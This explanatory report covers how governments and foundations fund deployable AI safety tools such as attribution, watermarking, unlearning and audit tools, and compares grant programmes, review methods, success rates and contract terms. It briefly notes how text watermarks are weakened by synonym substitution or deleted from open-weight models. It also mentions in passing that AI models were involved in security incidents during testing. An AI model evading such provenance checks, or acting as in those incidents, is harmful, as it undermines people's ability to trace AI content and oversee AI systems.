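# Public funding to steer AI safety research toward deployable technical tools: how funders choose and what has worked

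## What is a deployable safety tool, and why would it need public money?

AI safety research looks for ways to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through malfunction or misuse. Much of it results in papers for other researchers, but some aims to produce tools, meaning software that a newsroom, court, regulator or AI company could use to find out where a video came from, which data contributed to a model's answer, or whether a company's claims about its model are true. Governments and philanthropic foundations pay for part of this research. Funders who want tools have to decide which projects to support, who should receive the money and on what terms. Whether they should pay at all is not obvious, since companies routinely buy software developed without grants.

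The tools fall into four kinds: attribution, watermarking, unlearning, and tools that make AI systems easier to audit.

### Four kinds of tool

"Attribution" can mean two different tasks. One is content attribution, which means inferring which model, person or organisation produced a piece of content. A police laboratory might hold fake portraits from forty fraudulent dating profiles and want to know whether one image generator made all of them, which would weakly suggest that one group runs the profiles. *Face-trace* (2026), a study of synthetic faces, distinguishes this task from detection, which only determines whether an image is real or generated. Most methods train a classifier on images from known generators, each of which leaves faint regularities, or fingerprints, in its output. But developers keep releasing new generators, and most methods need retraining before they can recognise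 one, according to *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025). The *Face-trace* method sets aside images that match no known generator and sorts them into clusters, each of which may come from a new generator. Another approach, studied in *Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026), compares the suspect image with reference images from each candidate generator. Both approaches require sample images but no help from the developer, so a platform, a newsroom or the police can use them independently.

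Training-data attribution means inferring which training examples led a model to a given output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives a case: a language model prints what looks like somebody's home address, and whoever audits the training data wants to find the document it came from. The ideal test is to train the model again without the suspect document and see whether the answer changes. For a large model this is hopeless. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, mention one retraining method that needs over 100,000 networks. The cheaper route is an estimate called an influence function, which gives each training example $i$ the score

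$$g_{\text{query}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss on example $i$, which describes how training on that example would push the model's parameters. The term $g_{\text{query}}$ is the corresponding gradient for the output under investigation, and $H$, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A large score means that removing the example should change the output substantially. Cheng and colleagues estimated in mid-2024 that compressed gradients for 60 billion training sequences would fill about a petabyte of storage, which a large AI company can afford. The calculation also needs the model's parameters and training data, which outsiders lack.

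A watermark is a signal that a developer embeds in content when generating it and that a matching detector can later find. In text, the signal is a slight statistical bias in the model's word choices, which readers can't see, and in pictures it is in the pixels. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public detector where a journalist can upload a doubtful video and learn whether it carries the watermark of Google or of a partner such as OpenAI or NVIDIA. The developer has to add the watermark, but checking for it falls mainly to online platforms, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's account of a paper by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator.

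Watermarks can be paired with provenance metadata, a signed record attached to a file that states its origin and edits. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company uses both because the metadata holds more information but can be destroyed by a screenshot or a change of file format, which a watermark is more likely to survive. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) uses the term "attribution measures" broadly, to cover watermarks, provenance metadata, AI labels and context annotations.

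Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data or acquired certain knowledge. For example, a developer about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may first want to remove what the model has learned about making pathogens more dangerous, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. The most reliable method is to train again from scratch without the relevant texts, but this costs about as much as the first training did. Cheaper methods continue training for a short while to reduce performance on the unwanted material and maintain it on everything else, but they may only make the knowledge harder to reach rather than remove it. All of these methods require the weights, so the developer usually has to do the unlearning.

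Auditability is how far people other than the developer can check claims about an AI system. It depends on both the system and its surroundings, and auditability tools are anything that improves it, such as test suites, logs that nobody can alter undetected, and interfaces that let outsiders examine a model without being able to copy it. For example, a regulator might send an auditor to check a company's claim that its model refuses to help people break into computer networks. The auditor would need to bring tests the company has not seen, and the company would need to provide access to the model, along with a record showing that it is the one customers use.

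### Deployable, deployed, and the stages between

A tool is deployable if people outside the research team can use it, without the team's help, on the systems and content they deal with. It is deployed once someone outside the team uses it routinely, which may never happen even if the tool is deployable for years.

Many tools fail on "the content they actually face". One example is OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, for which the company has published figures. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 95% of 400-token passages (a token is a word or part of one) on subjects such as psychology, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. In a separate test on passages of the same length, detection fell from about 92% to 66% when testers replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when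 they replaced a quarter. A student trying to avoid detection would make at least that many changes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would also wrongly accuse about 100 students. OpenAI has opened the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, which seems right given these error rates.

Researchers can also misjudge what outsiders want. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) criticises its own field for focusing on technical and mathematical solutions without deeply understanding users' needs.

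Five stages of use show how far a tool has got: a paper, public code, a trial with an outside user, routine use, and measured reduction of harm. Engineers use an older scale, technology readiness levels, for a similar purpose. NASA developed it in 1974, according to KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, so that it could buy technologies at different stages of development for large space missions. *Appendix VIII*, from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the usual version. Level 1 is preliminary research on the basic concept, laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4, and at level 9 the technology operates successfully in its intended environment. The table applies both scales to an imaginary detector of cloned voices, whose users and 95% figure are also imaginary.

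| Stage of use | The voice detector at that stage | Nearest readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | A university team reports that its detector catches 95% of cloned clips in a collection the team made itself | 1 to 4 |
| Public code | Anyone can download the detector, though getting it to run takes an engineer and several emails to the team | No level of its own |
| Trial with an outside user | A police laboratory runs it for three months on telephone recordings from old fraud cases, and the team fixes what breaks | 5 to 7 |
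| Routine use | Examiners run it on every suspect recording without calling the team | 8 to 9 |
| Measured reduction of harm | Losses to voice fraud fall in regions whose police use it, compared with similar regions whose police do not | Beyond the scale |

The match is rough. Releasing code has no readiness level of its own, because readiness concerns how well a tool works and a release is little evidence of that. A team usually finds out during the trial whether its tool is deployable.

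Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the scale to machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. They put the handoff from research to product at level 5. This handoff is commonly called the "valley of death" because managers struggle to find the resources to take a project further. Two of their rules are awkward for detectors. A system gets the level of its least mature part, so an excellent classifier that depends on a student's improvised script gets the script's level. Any change to a component in use also sends the system back to level 7 or earlier. A voice detector will need such changes whenever a new cloning model evades it, so someone has to keep paying for updates after the grant ends.

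A tool can also reach level 9 with only one customer. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness Levels (ARL) Framework* addresses this by adding 17 dimensions of adoption risk, because the department considers solving the technical problems necessary but not sufficient. The dimensions cover whether the product does what buyers want at a price they will pay, how customers and competitors behave, whether the necessary inputs are available, and what social or political obstacles exist. This helps with the step from a trial to routine use, but not with the last stage, because a detector can sell widely without reducing the fraud that the public cares about.

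### The case for public money

The usual argument for public money is that companies that pay for safety tools don't receive all the benefit. When a social platform pays to catch cloned voices, much of the benefit goes to the people whose voices fraudsters copied and the people they would have fooled, who pay the platform nothing for it. The platform will therefore buy less detection than it would if it bore the harm itself. Developers can even have an incentive to withhold a tool. Cheng and colleagues concluded that AI companies have reason to keep training-data attribution to themselves, because disclosing their training data would expose them to legal claims and weaken any advantage they have in choosing it. Public support doesn't turn into revenue either. The broadcasting trade outlet IBC reported Ofcom research in which 85% of adults supported AI labels on online content and only 34%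 had ever seen one.

In economics, a public good is something that does not run out as more people use it and that its maker cannot withhold from those who do not pay. A published method for spotting cloned voices and a shared set of test recordings both qualify, but a detector behind a company's login does not, because the company can charge for it. The strict public-good argument therefore supports paying for methods, test data and standards. To justify paying for finished products, a funder has to show that third parties gain a lot and that the buyers' own gain is too small to cover the cost.

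Buyers also have trouble telling a good detector from a bad one. A vendor can quote accuracy on recordings it chose itself, and a bank that confirms only a few fakes a month cannot check the figure. If buyers cannot see quality, they will not pay extra for it, and vendors then have little reason to supply it. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are forcing governments to rebuild digital trust* describes a British evaluation framework, announced in February 2026, to test competing detectors against realistic fraud and impersonation. It followed an exercise with more than 350 participants, including police, Interpol and allied governments, that aimed to avoid relying solely on vendors' claims. Text watermarks are even harder for outsiders to judge. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that only the provider that holds the secret key can run its test, so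 nobody else can confirm the result.

Marking AI-generated content is also useful only when many developers do it. The public checker OpenAI launched in May 2026 covered only OpenAI's own content. Google's SynthID has spread much further. Other companies have adopted it, and it had marked over 100 billion images and videos by that month, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Yet many open-source models still produce unmarked content, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*, so someone who finds no watermark on a picture learns very little. The first developer to mark its output pays for it immediately, but most of the benefit comes after others join.

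The last obstacle is access to the models. Anyone can collect images and build a better classifier, but training-data attribution requires access to a model's internals, as *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) observes. Unlearning and many audits require it too. A start-up that builds such a tool can sell it only to the model developers, unless they agree to give others access. Research grants do little to solve this, because a grant can produce the tool but doesn't give anyone the right to use it on a company's model. Cheng and colleagues thought governments highly unlikely to mandate public access to training-data attribution.

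### The market that already exists

Some detection companies, however, are doing well without a grant. PYMNTS's *Modulate Raises $25 Million to Expand Audio AI Efforts* (2026) reports that Modulate, which analyses voice recordings, raised the money in September 2026. The company says its models process more than 10 million hours of audio a month, though this includes work on harassment and customer service as well as deepfakes. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) covers the deal alongside other investments in voice biometrics and deepfake defence, and gives a forecast of nearly 5.5 billion checks a year by 2028. The forecast deserves some caution because the outlet, Biometric Update, also has its name on a report about the deepfake detection market.

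Buyers have a clear reason to pay for these tools. The FBI counted more than 22,000 complaints of AI-related fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. In research by PYMNTS, 58% of companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue said they had encountered AI-generated documents or deepfake attacks within a year. A bank that wires money because it was fooled by a cloned voice may bear the loss itself. When the buyer is also the victim, harm to third parties no longer justifies public funding, and a funder should hesitate before subsidising a product that investors already finance.

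This does not apply to every kind of deepfake. Sexual images of a private person, or a fake recording of a candidate, hurt people who are not looking to buy detection software and could do little with it if they had it. Investment also doesn't show that the detectors work well. Investors are betting that banks will buy detectors, and banks may buy ones that work badly on next year's fake voices.

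So a funder has to know which gap it is trying to close. In some cases no adequate tool exists. Training-data attribution for large language models is nearly such a case. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still calls it a fundamental open problem. *Under the Influence* (2026) argues that earlier tests on these models' training data did not check whether the high-scoring examples had the property in question or only a feature that often accompanies it. In such cases the funder has to pay for research, whether it pays for effort in advance or for results at the end.

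In other cases the tool exists but nobody uses it. OpenAI had a method for watermarking text in 2024 but decided not to put it into ChatGPT after almost 30% of users in a company survey said they would use the service less if it did. It began a rollout in the European Union only in October 2026, once the law there required marking. Another grant for a better watermark would probably not have changed those users' minds in 2024. A rule that also bound OpenAI's competitors might have made the objection matter less, because users would have had fewer unmarked services to switch to.

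## Who pays for this research, and how do they pick among applicants?

Few funders seem to have a budget reserved for attribution, watermarking, unlearning and auditability. The money usually comes from wider programmes for AI safety, responsible AI or start-ups, where a team with a cloned-voice detector may compete against economists and mathematicians. The programmes' headline budgets are therefore much larger than the amount that reaches people building these tools.

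### British public money

The most notable British funder is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), the government promised another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) both give the sum but not the period it covers. If all of it arrives by 2030, it will raise the institute's planned budget for the four years after 2025/26 by half.

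Much of this money is not for outside researchers. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff to pay, and the Treasury described the £120 million as money for testing, research and technical standards, with no mention of grants. On its website, the institute puts the grants it can mobilise at more than £15 million. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, has far more to give. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* puts UKRI's commitment at £1.6 billion over four years, but that covers all kinds of AI.

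AISI has run three grant programmes. The oldest, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, pays for research on protecting hospitals, markets, workplaces and other parts of society from the effects of AI. Ministers launched it at the Seoul summit in May 2024 with a pledge of up to £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. The first phase had £4 million, and the government promised the rest for later phases in *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. AISI chose 20 projects and awarded each up to £200,000. Its *Grants* page lists the programme as closed, with those 20 projects in progress and no second phase, and it is unclear what happened to the other £4.5 million.

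The missing phase of larger grants matters more for tools than for papers. AISI designed the first phase for exploratory and proof-of-concept work, and planned to use its results to decide where the larger grants should go. A team could build a prototype with £200,000, but would then need more funding to test it with an outside user.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million, again in grants of up to £200,000, for work on the misuse of AI, human oversight and the protection of critical systems. The government gave priority to projects that would not happen otherwise and promised to announce winners within 12 weeks (UK government, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*). Applications closed on 1 August 2025 (DSIT, 2025). No list of winners seems to be public.

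The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. It started in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* had named the first winners. All the money seems to have gone to those 60 projects, which would make the average grant £450,000. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as available and promised a second round in the summer. But a later version of the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes the money as already awarded and calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

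AISI announced follow-up rounds for two of its three programmes, but there is no public sign that either has taken place. Budgets change, so this need not mean anyone acted in bad faith. Still, a research group can't hire an engineer to keep a detector up to date if the money depends on a round that may not open.

Few of these grants are for the four kinds of tool. Judging by their titles, perhaps three or four of the 20 systemic projects come close. One at Imperial College London is on certified AI inference, which could help an auditor confirm which model produced an answer. Researchers at Oxford, McGill and the Quebec institute Mila are working on AI agents that assess the truth of information. The Alignment Project is further from these tools, and it would be a mistake to count its £27 million as money for deployable ones. AISI picked out three of its projects to show the range: one applies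 the economics of incentives to AI, one studies the algorithms used in training, and one, from the non-profit LawZero, aims to build an AI system that is safe by design. LawZero's system would track how trustworthy its web sources are, but for its own use, and it would not tell a newsroom where a video came from.

### Other governments and private donors

India has come closest to a programme specifically for these tools. The government's IndiaAI Mission has a "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar, and its first call for proposals included machine unlearning and algorithm auditing among its themes. That call drew more than 2,000 proposals, and IndiaAI selected eight. The second call asked for deepfake detection, bias mitigation and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake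 Detection* (2025) lists five winners, three of them deepfake detectors, from more than 400 proposals. The ministry did not announce how much each would receive, so nobody can compare the programme's cost with Britain's.

The second Indian call opened on 10 December 2024, and the ministry named the winners on 7 October 2025. Ten months is not unusual for a public grant, but it is long for this subject, because a team that designed its detector around the voice-cloning models of late 2024 would have had to revise its plan before the project began.

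The European Union funds some toolmakers through a scheme for start-ups, the European Innovation Council's Accelerator. It selected identifAI, an Italian company that detects deepfakes, for a grant of €2.5 million and a possible share investment of up to €10 million more. The company was one of 35 in a round worth €84 million in grants, according to Biometric Update's *identifAI secures €2.5M EU grant for deepfake detection technology*. The Council said it chose companies for their "transformative technologies and strong commercial promise". Those criteria don't include safety, so a detector that banks would buy has better prospects of funding than one that would mainly help victims of fake sexual images.

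Canada and Australia are listed as partners in the Alignment Project through their AI safety institutes and, in Canada's case, also through the research organisation CIFAR. In the United States, the money is spread across dozens of agencies, and spending records often don't show that a grant involves AI. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) gives the best overview, using calls for proposals instead of spending records. Its findings are mostly about grant conditions and are discussed later.

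The AI Safety Fund is a private funder that pools money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with gifts from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) named 11 recipients, who had received more than $5 million in total. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. The call for synthetic content proposals best fits a maker of watermarks or detectors. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funds AI safety research.

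Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences all support both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. A researcher whose idea doesn't appeal to these four has fewer independent places to apply than the number of programmes suggests.

### From application to grant

Most of these programmes use some form of panel review. For the systemic grants, two UKRI bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the competition for AISI. More than 150 outside reviewers read over 300 applications and shortlisted 82. Shortlisted applicants then had to supply a detailed budget and information about their partners. A panel of experts, chaired by the chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, judged the shortlist on merit and potential impact. AISI then chose 20, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The panel's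 ranking was advisory, so AISI could pass over a highly rated project that did not suit the programme's aims. A funder that wants tools needs this freedom, since reviewers from universities may prefer a clever method to a useful one.

The Alignment Project does more of the work before its panel meets. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first send a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they will deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. Assessors judge whether it is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. Each applicant who passes gets a "research sponsor", who spends four weeks helping to improve the proposal. A panel that does not include the sponsors then assesses the revised proposal.

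"Actionable" is the criterion closest to deployability. To meet it, a proposal needs tangible outputs, a plan for getting findings to the people who could use them, and some thought about what industry or regulators need, but it need not name a user. A team could satisfy the criterion by promising to brief a regulator that had never asked for the tool.

The research sponsor is a good idea for newcomers. A mathematician who has never worked on AI may have a useful method but not know which safety problem it fits, and four weeks with a specialist can fix that. But the sponsor also nudges the proposal towards what the funder already thinks is important, and the panel can't easily tell how much of the final version the applicant could have written alone.

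The Alignment Project is a joint funding call with 16 backers, including government bodies, AI companies, philanthropies and investors. Applicants fill in one form instead of writing a version for each backer, and each backer may then score the full proposals by its own criteria. A proposal with a middling score from the panel can therefore still win if one backer likes it, and a good score does not guarantee funding.

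Other funders don't use a committee. In an ARPA-style programme, named after the American defence research agency that made the model famous, one director writes the plan, picks the teams, sets milestones and can stop or redirect the work. The director may ask experts for advice but doesn't need a majority to agree. If one of five reviewers thinks a proposal for an unusual watermark is brilliant and the other four think it will probably fail, a committee that averages their scores would reject it. A director who agrees with the one supporter can fund it for six months to test the idea. However, if the director has poor judgement, every grant in the programme suffers.

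Regranting spreads that power over several people. A foundation gives each of them a budget and lets them choose recipients, often researchers they already know, and mainly checks that the payments are legal. This can take days, whereas a panel takes months, so it suits a student who needs a small sum to turn a script into working software. But someone who doesn't know any of the regrantors may never hear that the money exists.

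The AI Safety Fund's donors also delegated decisions, though to an organisation, the Meridian Institute, which managed the fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum's founding members are the four AI companies that pay into the fund, so an association of AI developers now runs it instead of an outside body. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

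### What a success rate can and cannot show

Funders often announce how many people applied. The table gives the published figures and the acceptance rates calculated from them. Where a funder gave only a minimum, such as "over 800", the true rate is slightly lower than the one shown.

| Call | Applications | Shortlist | Funded | Success rate | Share of shortlist funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
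| Alignment Project | over 800 | 101 | 60 | 7.5% | 59% |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | over 300 | 82 | 20 | 6.7% | 24% |
| IndiaAI, first call | over 2,000 | not announced | 8 | 0.4% | unknown |
| IndiaAI, second call | over 400 | not announced | 5 | 1.25% | unknown |
| European Innovation Council round | 453 | 88 | 35 | 7.7% | 40% |

The success rates don't show that IndiaAI has the highest standards or that its winners are exceptional. A success rate depends on how many people apply, which depends on how broad the call is and how much work the form takes. An expression of interest that someone can write in an afternoon will attract people with little chance of winning. The European figure counts only full applications, so it leaves out companies that gave up or failed at an earlier stage.

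The success rate also depends on the budget. The Alignment Project opened with £15 million, which would have paid for about 33 projects at an average of £450,000 each, a success rate of 4%. The extra £12 million raised the rate to 7.5% without any change in the proposals. This suggests that the assessors thought a fair number of the projects beyond the original budget were worth funding, or at least that they were willing to fund them once they had the money.

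The last column is more informative because it shows which stage was more selective. The Alignment Project rejected seven in eight applicants on the basis of at most 1,200 words and a list of earlier work, but those it shortlisted had a better than even chance of funding. The systemic grants programme rejected a smaller share at the start and a much larger share at the end, after applicants had prepared detailed budgets. This probably frustrated the British applicants rejected at the final stage, but AISI had examined their projects more closely.

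Rejected applications also take up researchers' time. If each of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project spent three days applying, which is a guess, together they used about ten years of one researcher's working time. Some of that time was still useful, because writing a proposal can improve an idea and the applicant can send the text to another funder. With a success rate of 0.4%, however, most of the effort that goes into a call is spent on proposals the funder rejects.

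### Can reviewers recognise the best proposals?

Errors in review do more harm when the success rate is low. In a hypothetical call with 800 applications, 80 are strong, and reviewers fund half of the strong ones and one in 36 of the weak ones. They therefore fund 40 strong projects and 20 weak ones, and leave 40 strong projects with nothing. Even though reviewers reject 97% of the weak applications, there are so many of them that a third of the grants go to weak projects.

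Nobody outside AISI can say how closely this resembles the real programmes, because AISI has not published how often its reviewers agreed. There is some reason to doubt the early rounds, because the Alignment Project's timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first-stage results. With over 800 applications, assessors would have had to read about 160 every working day. The process may have taken longer, since AISI had planned to decide by November but did not announce the winners until February. But a quick reading of a short text will favour applicants who write well and whose names the reader knows, and it may also favour familiar problems.

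Expert reviewers are also scarce. Bateyko and Levy found one notice in which the US State Department restricted funding for AI projects partly because it had no expert who could evaluate them. Excluding a whole category of work is crude, though perhaps more honest than asking unqualified reviewers to score it.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) told applicants in *Systemic AI Safety Grants* that it might use "partial randomisation" to draw up the shortlist. In a typical scheme of this kind, reviewers pass the clearly good proposals and reject the clearly bad ones, and a lottery decides among the rest. The funder thus treats a score of 7.1 as no better than a 7.0. When AISI later described the selection, it credited the shortlist to the reviewers and did not mention a lottery.

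That is a pity if it means no draw took place, because a lottery is also the simplest way to find out what a grant achieves. A funder normally sees what became of the projects it supported and knows little about those it rejected. If the supported projects do well, the reason may be good reviewing or the money, or the teams might have done well anyway. When a lottery decides which of several similar proposals get funded, later differences between the funded and unfunded groups come mostly from the grant. To learn whether review scores predict results, the funder would also have to follow up some low-scoring projects, which hardly anyone wants to fund deliberately.

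### What the recipient has to agree to

The contract terms on who may use the results differ between AISI's programmes. Winners of the systemic grants own what they make, but they must try to get their findings to the public and release any software under an open-source licence, unless UKRI agrees otherwise in writing. This rule is valuable for tools because it guarantees the second stage of use, public code, at almost no cost to the funder. It does not guarantee that anyone outside the team can get the code to run.

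Under the Alignment Project's standard contract, recipients again keep their intellectual property, but DSIT receives a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use everything they produce in support of other projects. The licence also covers selling products that contain the work. DSIT can pass these rights on, so a newspaper or a charity could get a funded audit tool through the department without the researchers' permission. But the intellectual property section doesn't oblige anyone to publish code, so an outsider has to know that the tool exists and persuade either DSIT or the researchers to share it. These terms apply only to projects that DSIT pays for. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says the contract is non-negotiable and that the other backers may set their own terms.

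To comply with British subsidy rules, recipients of Alignment Project grants must confirm that the funded work is non-commercial research and that they are not carrying out economic activities with it. This is awkward for applicants who hope to develop a product, yet the project accepts companies, under additional terms, and offers applicants introductions to venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions". The requirement and the offer are compatible if the grant pays for the method and an investor pays for the product. But the work needed to turn a method into a product, such as writing documentation, answering users' questions and fixing what breaks in a trial, does not clearly belong to either. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) does plan for commercial results in its basic research contract, which sets out what recipients owe if the results turn out to have a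 market.

DSIT also pays in arrears. A team spends the money first, then claims it by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim, so the team might not recover March salaries until mid-May. This hardly affects a large university, but a four-person non-profit with £15,000 a month in wages needs about £40,000 in the bank before it can accept the grant, unless AISI agrees to make an exceptional advance payment. The rule protects taxpayers against teams that take the money and deliver nothing, but it also keeps out some of the small groups that might build practical tools.

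Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. If DSIT thinks progress is unsatisfactory, it can suspend payment, reduce the grant or demand money back, though it normally has to give the recipient a chance to fix the problem first. These powers would let an official stop a failing project within weeks. Recipients report every month, and at the end of the project they submit an evaluation that AISI checks against the agreed outcomes.

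Reports only help if they track the right outcomes. AISI wanted the systemic grants to produce tools that governments could adopt quickly. But its main criteria for the first phase's success were finding promising directions for larger grants and building a shared understanding of the field. A project could meet both without producing anything that anyone outside the team had tried.

Some funders bring the user in from the start. The applicants for AI Vishleshak, one of India's deepfake detectors, are IIT Mandi, a technical university, and the Directorate of Forensic Services of the state of Himachal Pradesh. The directorate can supply recordings and disputed signatures like those it handles, and can say early on if the tool doesn't fit the way its examiners work. Under one of the British systemic grants, the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator,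 jointly leads a project on AI in hazardous industries. Neither arrangement obliges the public body to adopt the result.

Responsible AI UK, a national research programme, uses a lighter version. Before work begins, a project with an outside partner needs a signed agreement on who owns the results, who may use them and how to publish them (RAi UK, 2025). The partner must also sign the final report. Signing takes little effort, but it is harder for researchers to describe a tool as useful to a police force if an officer from that force has to sign the report.

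### What American agencies write into their calls

An American agency can rarely add rules to a grant once it has started, so it has to put its requirements in the call for applications. Bateyko and Levy give the example of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which paid for security cameras in public housing to reduce crime. Some housing officials used the cameras, with facial recognition, to track tenants and collect evidence for evictions. Members of Congress asked the department to step in, but the officials had not broken any condition of the grant. The department banned automated surveillance in later rounds.

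To see how common such gaps are, the two researchers collected 40,514 calls that federal agencies outside defence and intelligence published between 2009 and 2024. They searched for terms such as "machine learning", read the 633 documents that matched, and were left with 407 calls that either funded AI or encouraged recipients to use it. Only 60 of these made an AI tool a main outcome of the grant, and the tools were of any sort, including one for finding protected species in the Gulf of Mexico. Another 124 asked for research, 108 for education and training, and six for partnerships with business. The remaining 109 only suggested AI as a way to do something else.

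Nine of the 407 set conditions specific to AI. Most of the conditions that Bateyko and Levy describe are bans or simple disclosure requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning for treating polluted water, and the Library of Congress barred recipients from making teaching materials with generative AI. The most useful precedent for auditability is a 2018 call from the National Institute of Justice for tools against human trafficking, which required recipients to hand over their working prototypes at the end so that a third party could audit them. This condition is easy to copy, and it lets the team know from the first day that an outsider will test their tool.

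No government-wide rule requires agencies to do more. The White House budget office requires federal agencies to manage risks when they buy certain AI systems, but it exempted grants under both President Biden and President Trump. Bateyko and Levy acknowledge that many projects use too little AI to justify extra oversight. But they also found 25 grant calls in areas such as policing, education and health care where comparable purchases might have triggered that oversight.

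Small applicants struggle with the paperwork that added grant conditions create. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on grants testified that having to certify compliance can delay applicants or shut them out. A funder of safety tools should probably set only one or two conditions that bear directly on the tools' use, such as open code or a prototype for outside testing.

Agencies don't have to upload the full text of their calls to the central website, and the study's data don't include the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health, two of the biggest research funders. DARPA, the defence research agency, is also missing because the study excluded defence. The nine calls show how agencies such as the Department of Energy or the State Department treat AI when it comes up in their grants, but the agencies that pay for much of America's basic research on AI may write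 quite different terms.

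## How do funders decide which safety problems to pay for?

Funders rule out many projects when they choose the topic of a call for proposals, before anyone applies. If a funder asks for work on misaligned AI agents, a team with a good cloned-voice detector can't get funding from that call, however fair the reviewers are. Funders choose topics using formal tests, expert opinion and counts of what researchers already publish, and governments also choose them for political reasons.

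### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Many philanthropies, especially those close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per pound, compare problems by three tests. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how little money and work already go into it. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Coefficient Giving has long used these tests to choose the areas it funds.

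The tests can be written as a product, in which the first fraction is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra pound}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in spending}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in spending}}{\text{extra pound}}$$

An example is a watermark for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose, using invented figures, that untraceable output from these models does £200 million of harm a year, that the world spends £2 million a year on watermarking it, and that doubling the spending would solve 5% of the problem. An extra £1 million raises spending by half, solves about 2.5% of the problem and prevents £5 million of harm a year. If the world already spent £20 million a year, the same £1 million would raise spending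 by only 5% and prevent £500,000 of harm a year. The grant would then take two years to pay for itself instead of a few months.

The hardest part is choosing the figures. The usual text watermark acts while the software picks each word, and anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can delete that step. The mark therefore has to be in the weights and survive when users retrain the model. Even a perfect mark would prevent only part of the harm, because fraudsters could keep using models that are already public, and this makes the problem less important. Low spending is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that nobody has thought of the problem or that several good teams looked at it and gave up.

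Tractability also depends on whether developers adopt the watermark. The developer of an open-weight model gains little from a mark that makes its users easier to trace, and a grant to a university doesn't change that. The watermark probably rates well on neglectedness, moderately on importance and badly on tractability. A funder with a different estimate of how much retraining the watermark can survive might reasonably rate it differently.

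### The questions DARPA asks

DARPA examines each proposed programme separately, using the eight questions in its *Heilmeier Catechism*. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote them. The table gives the questions in shortened form, with answers from an imaginary team that wants to build the open-weight watermark.

| Question | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Release a language model whose text a detector can recognise, whoever runs the model |
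| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Software adds the mark as it picks each word, and users can delete that step |
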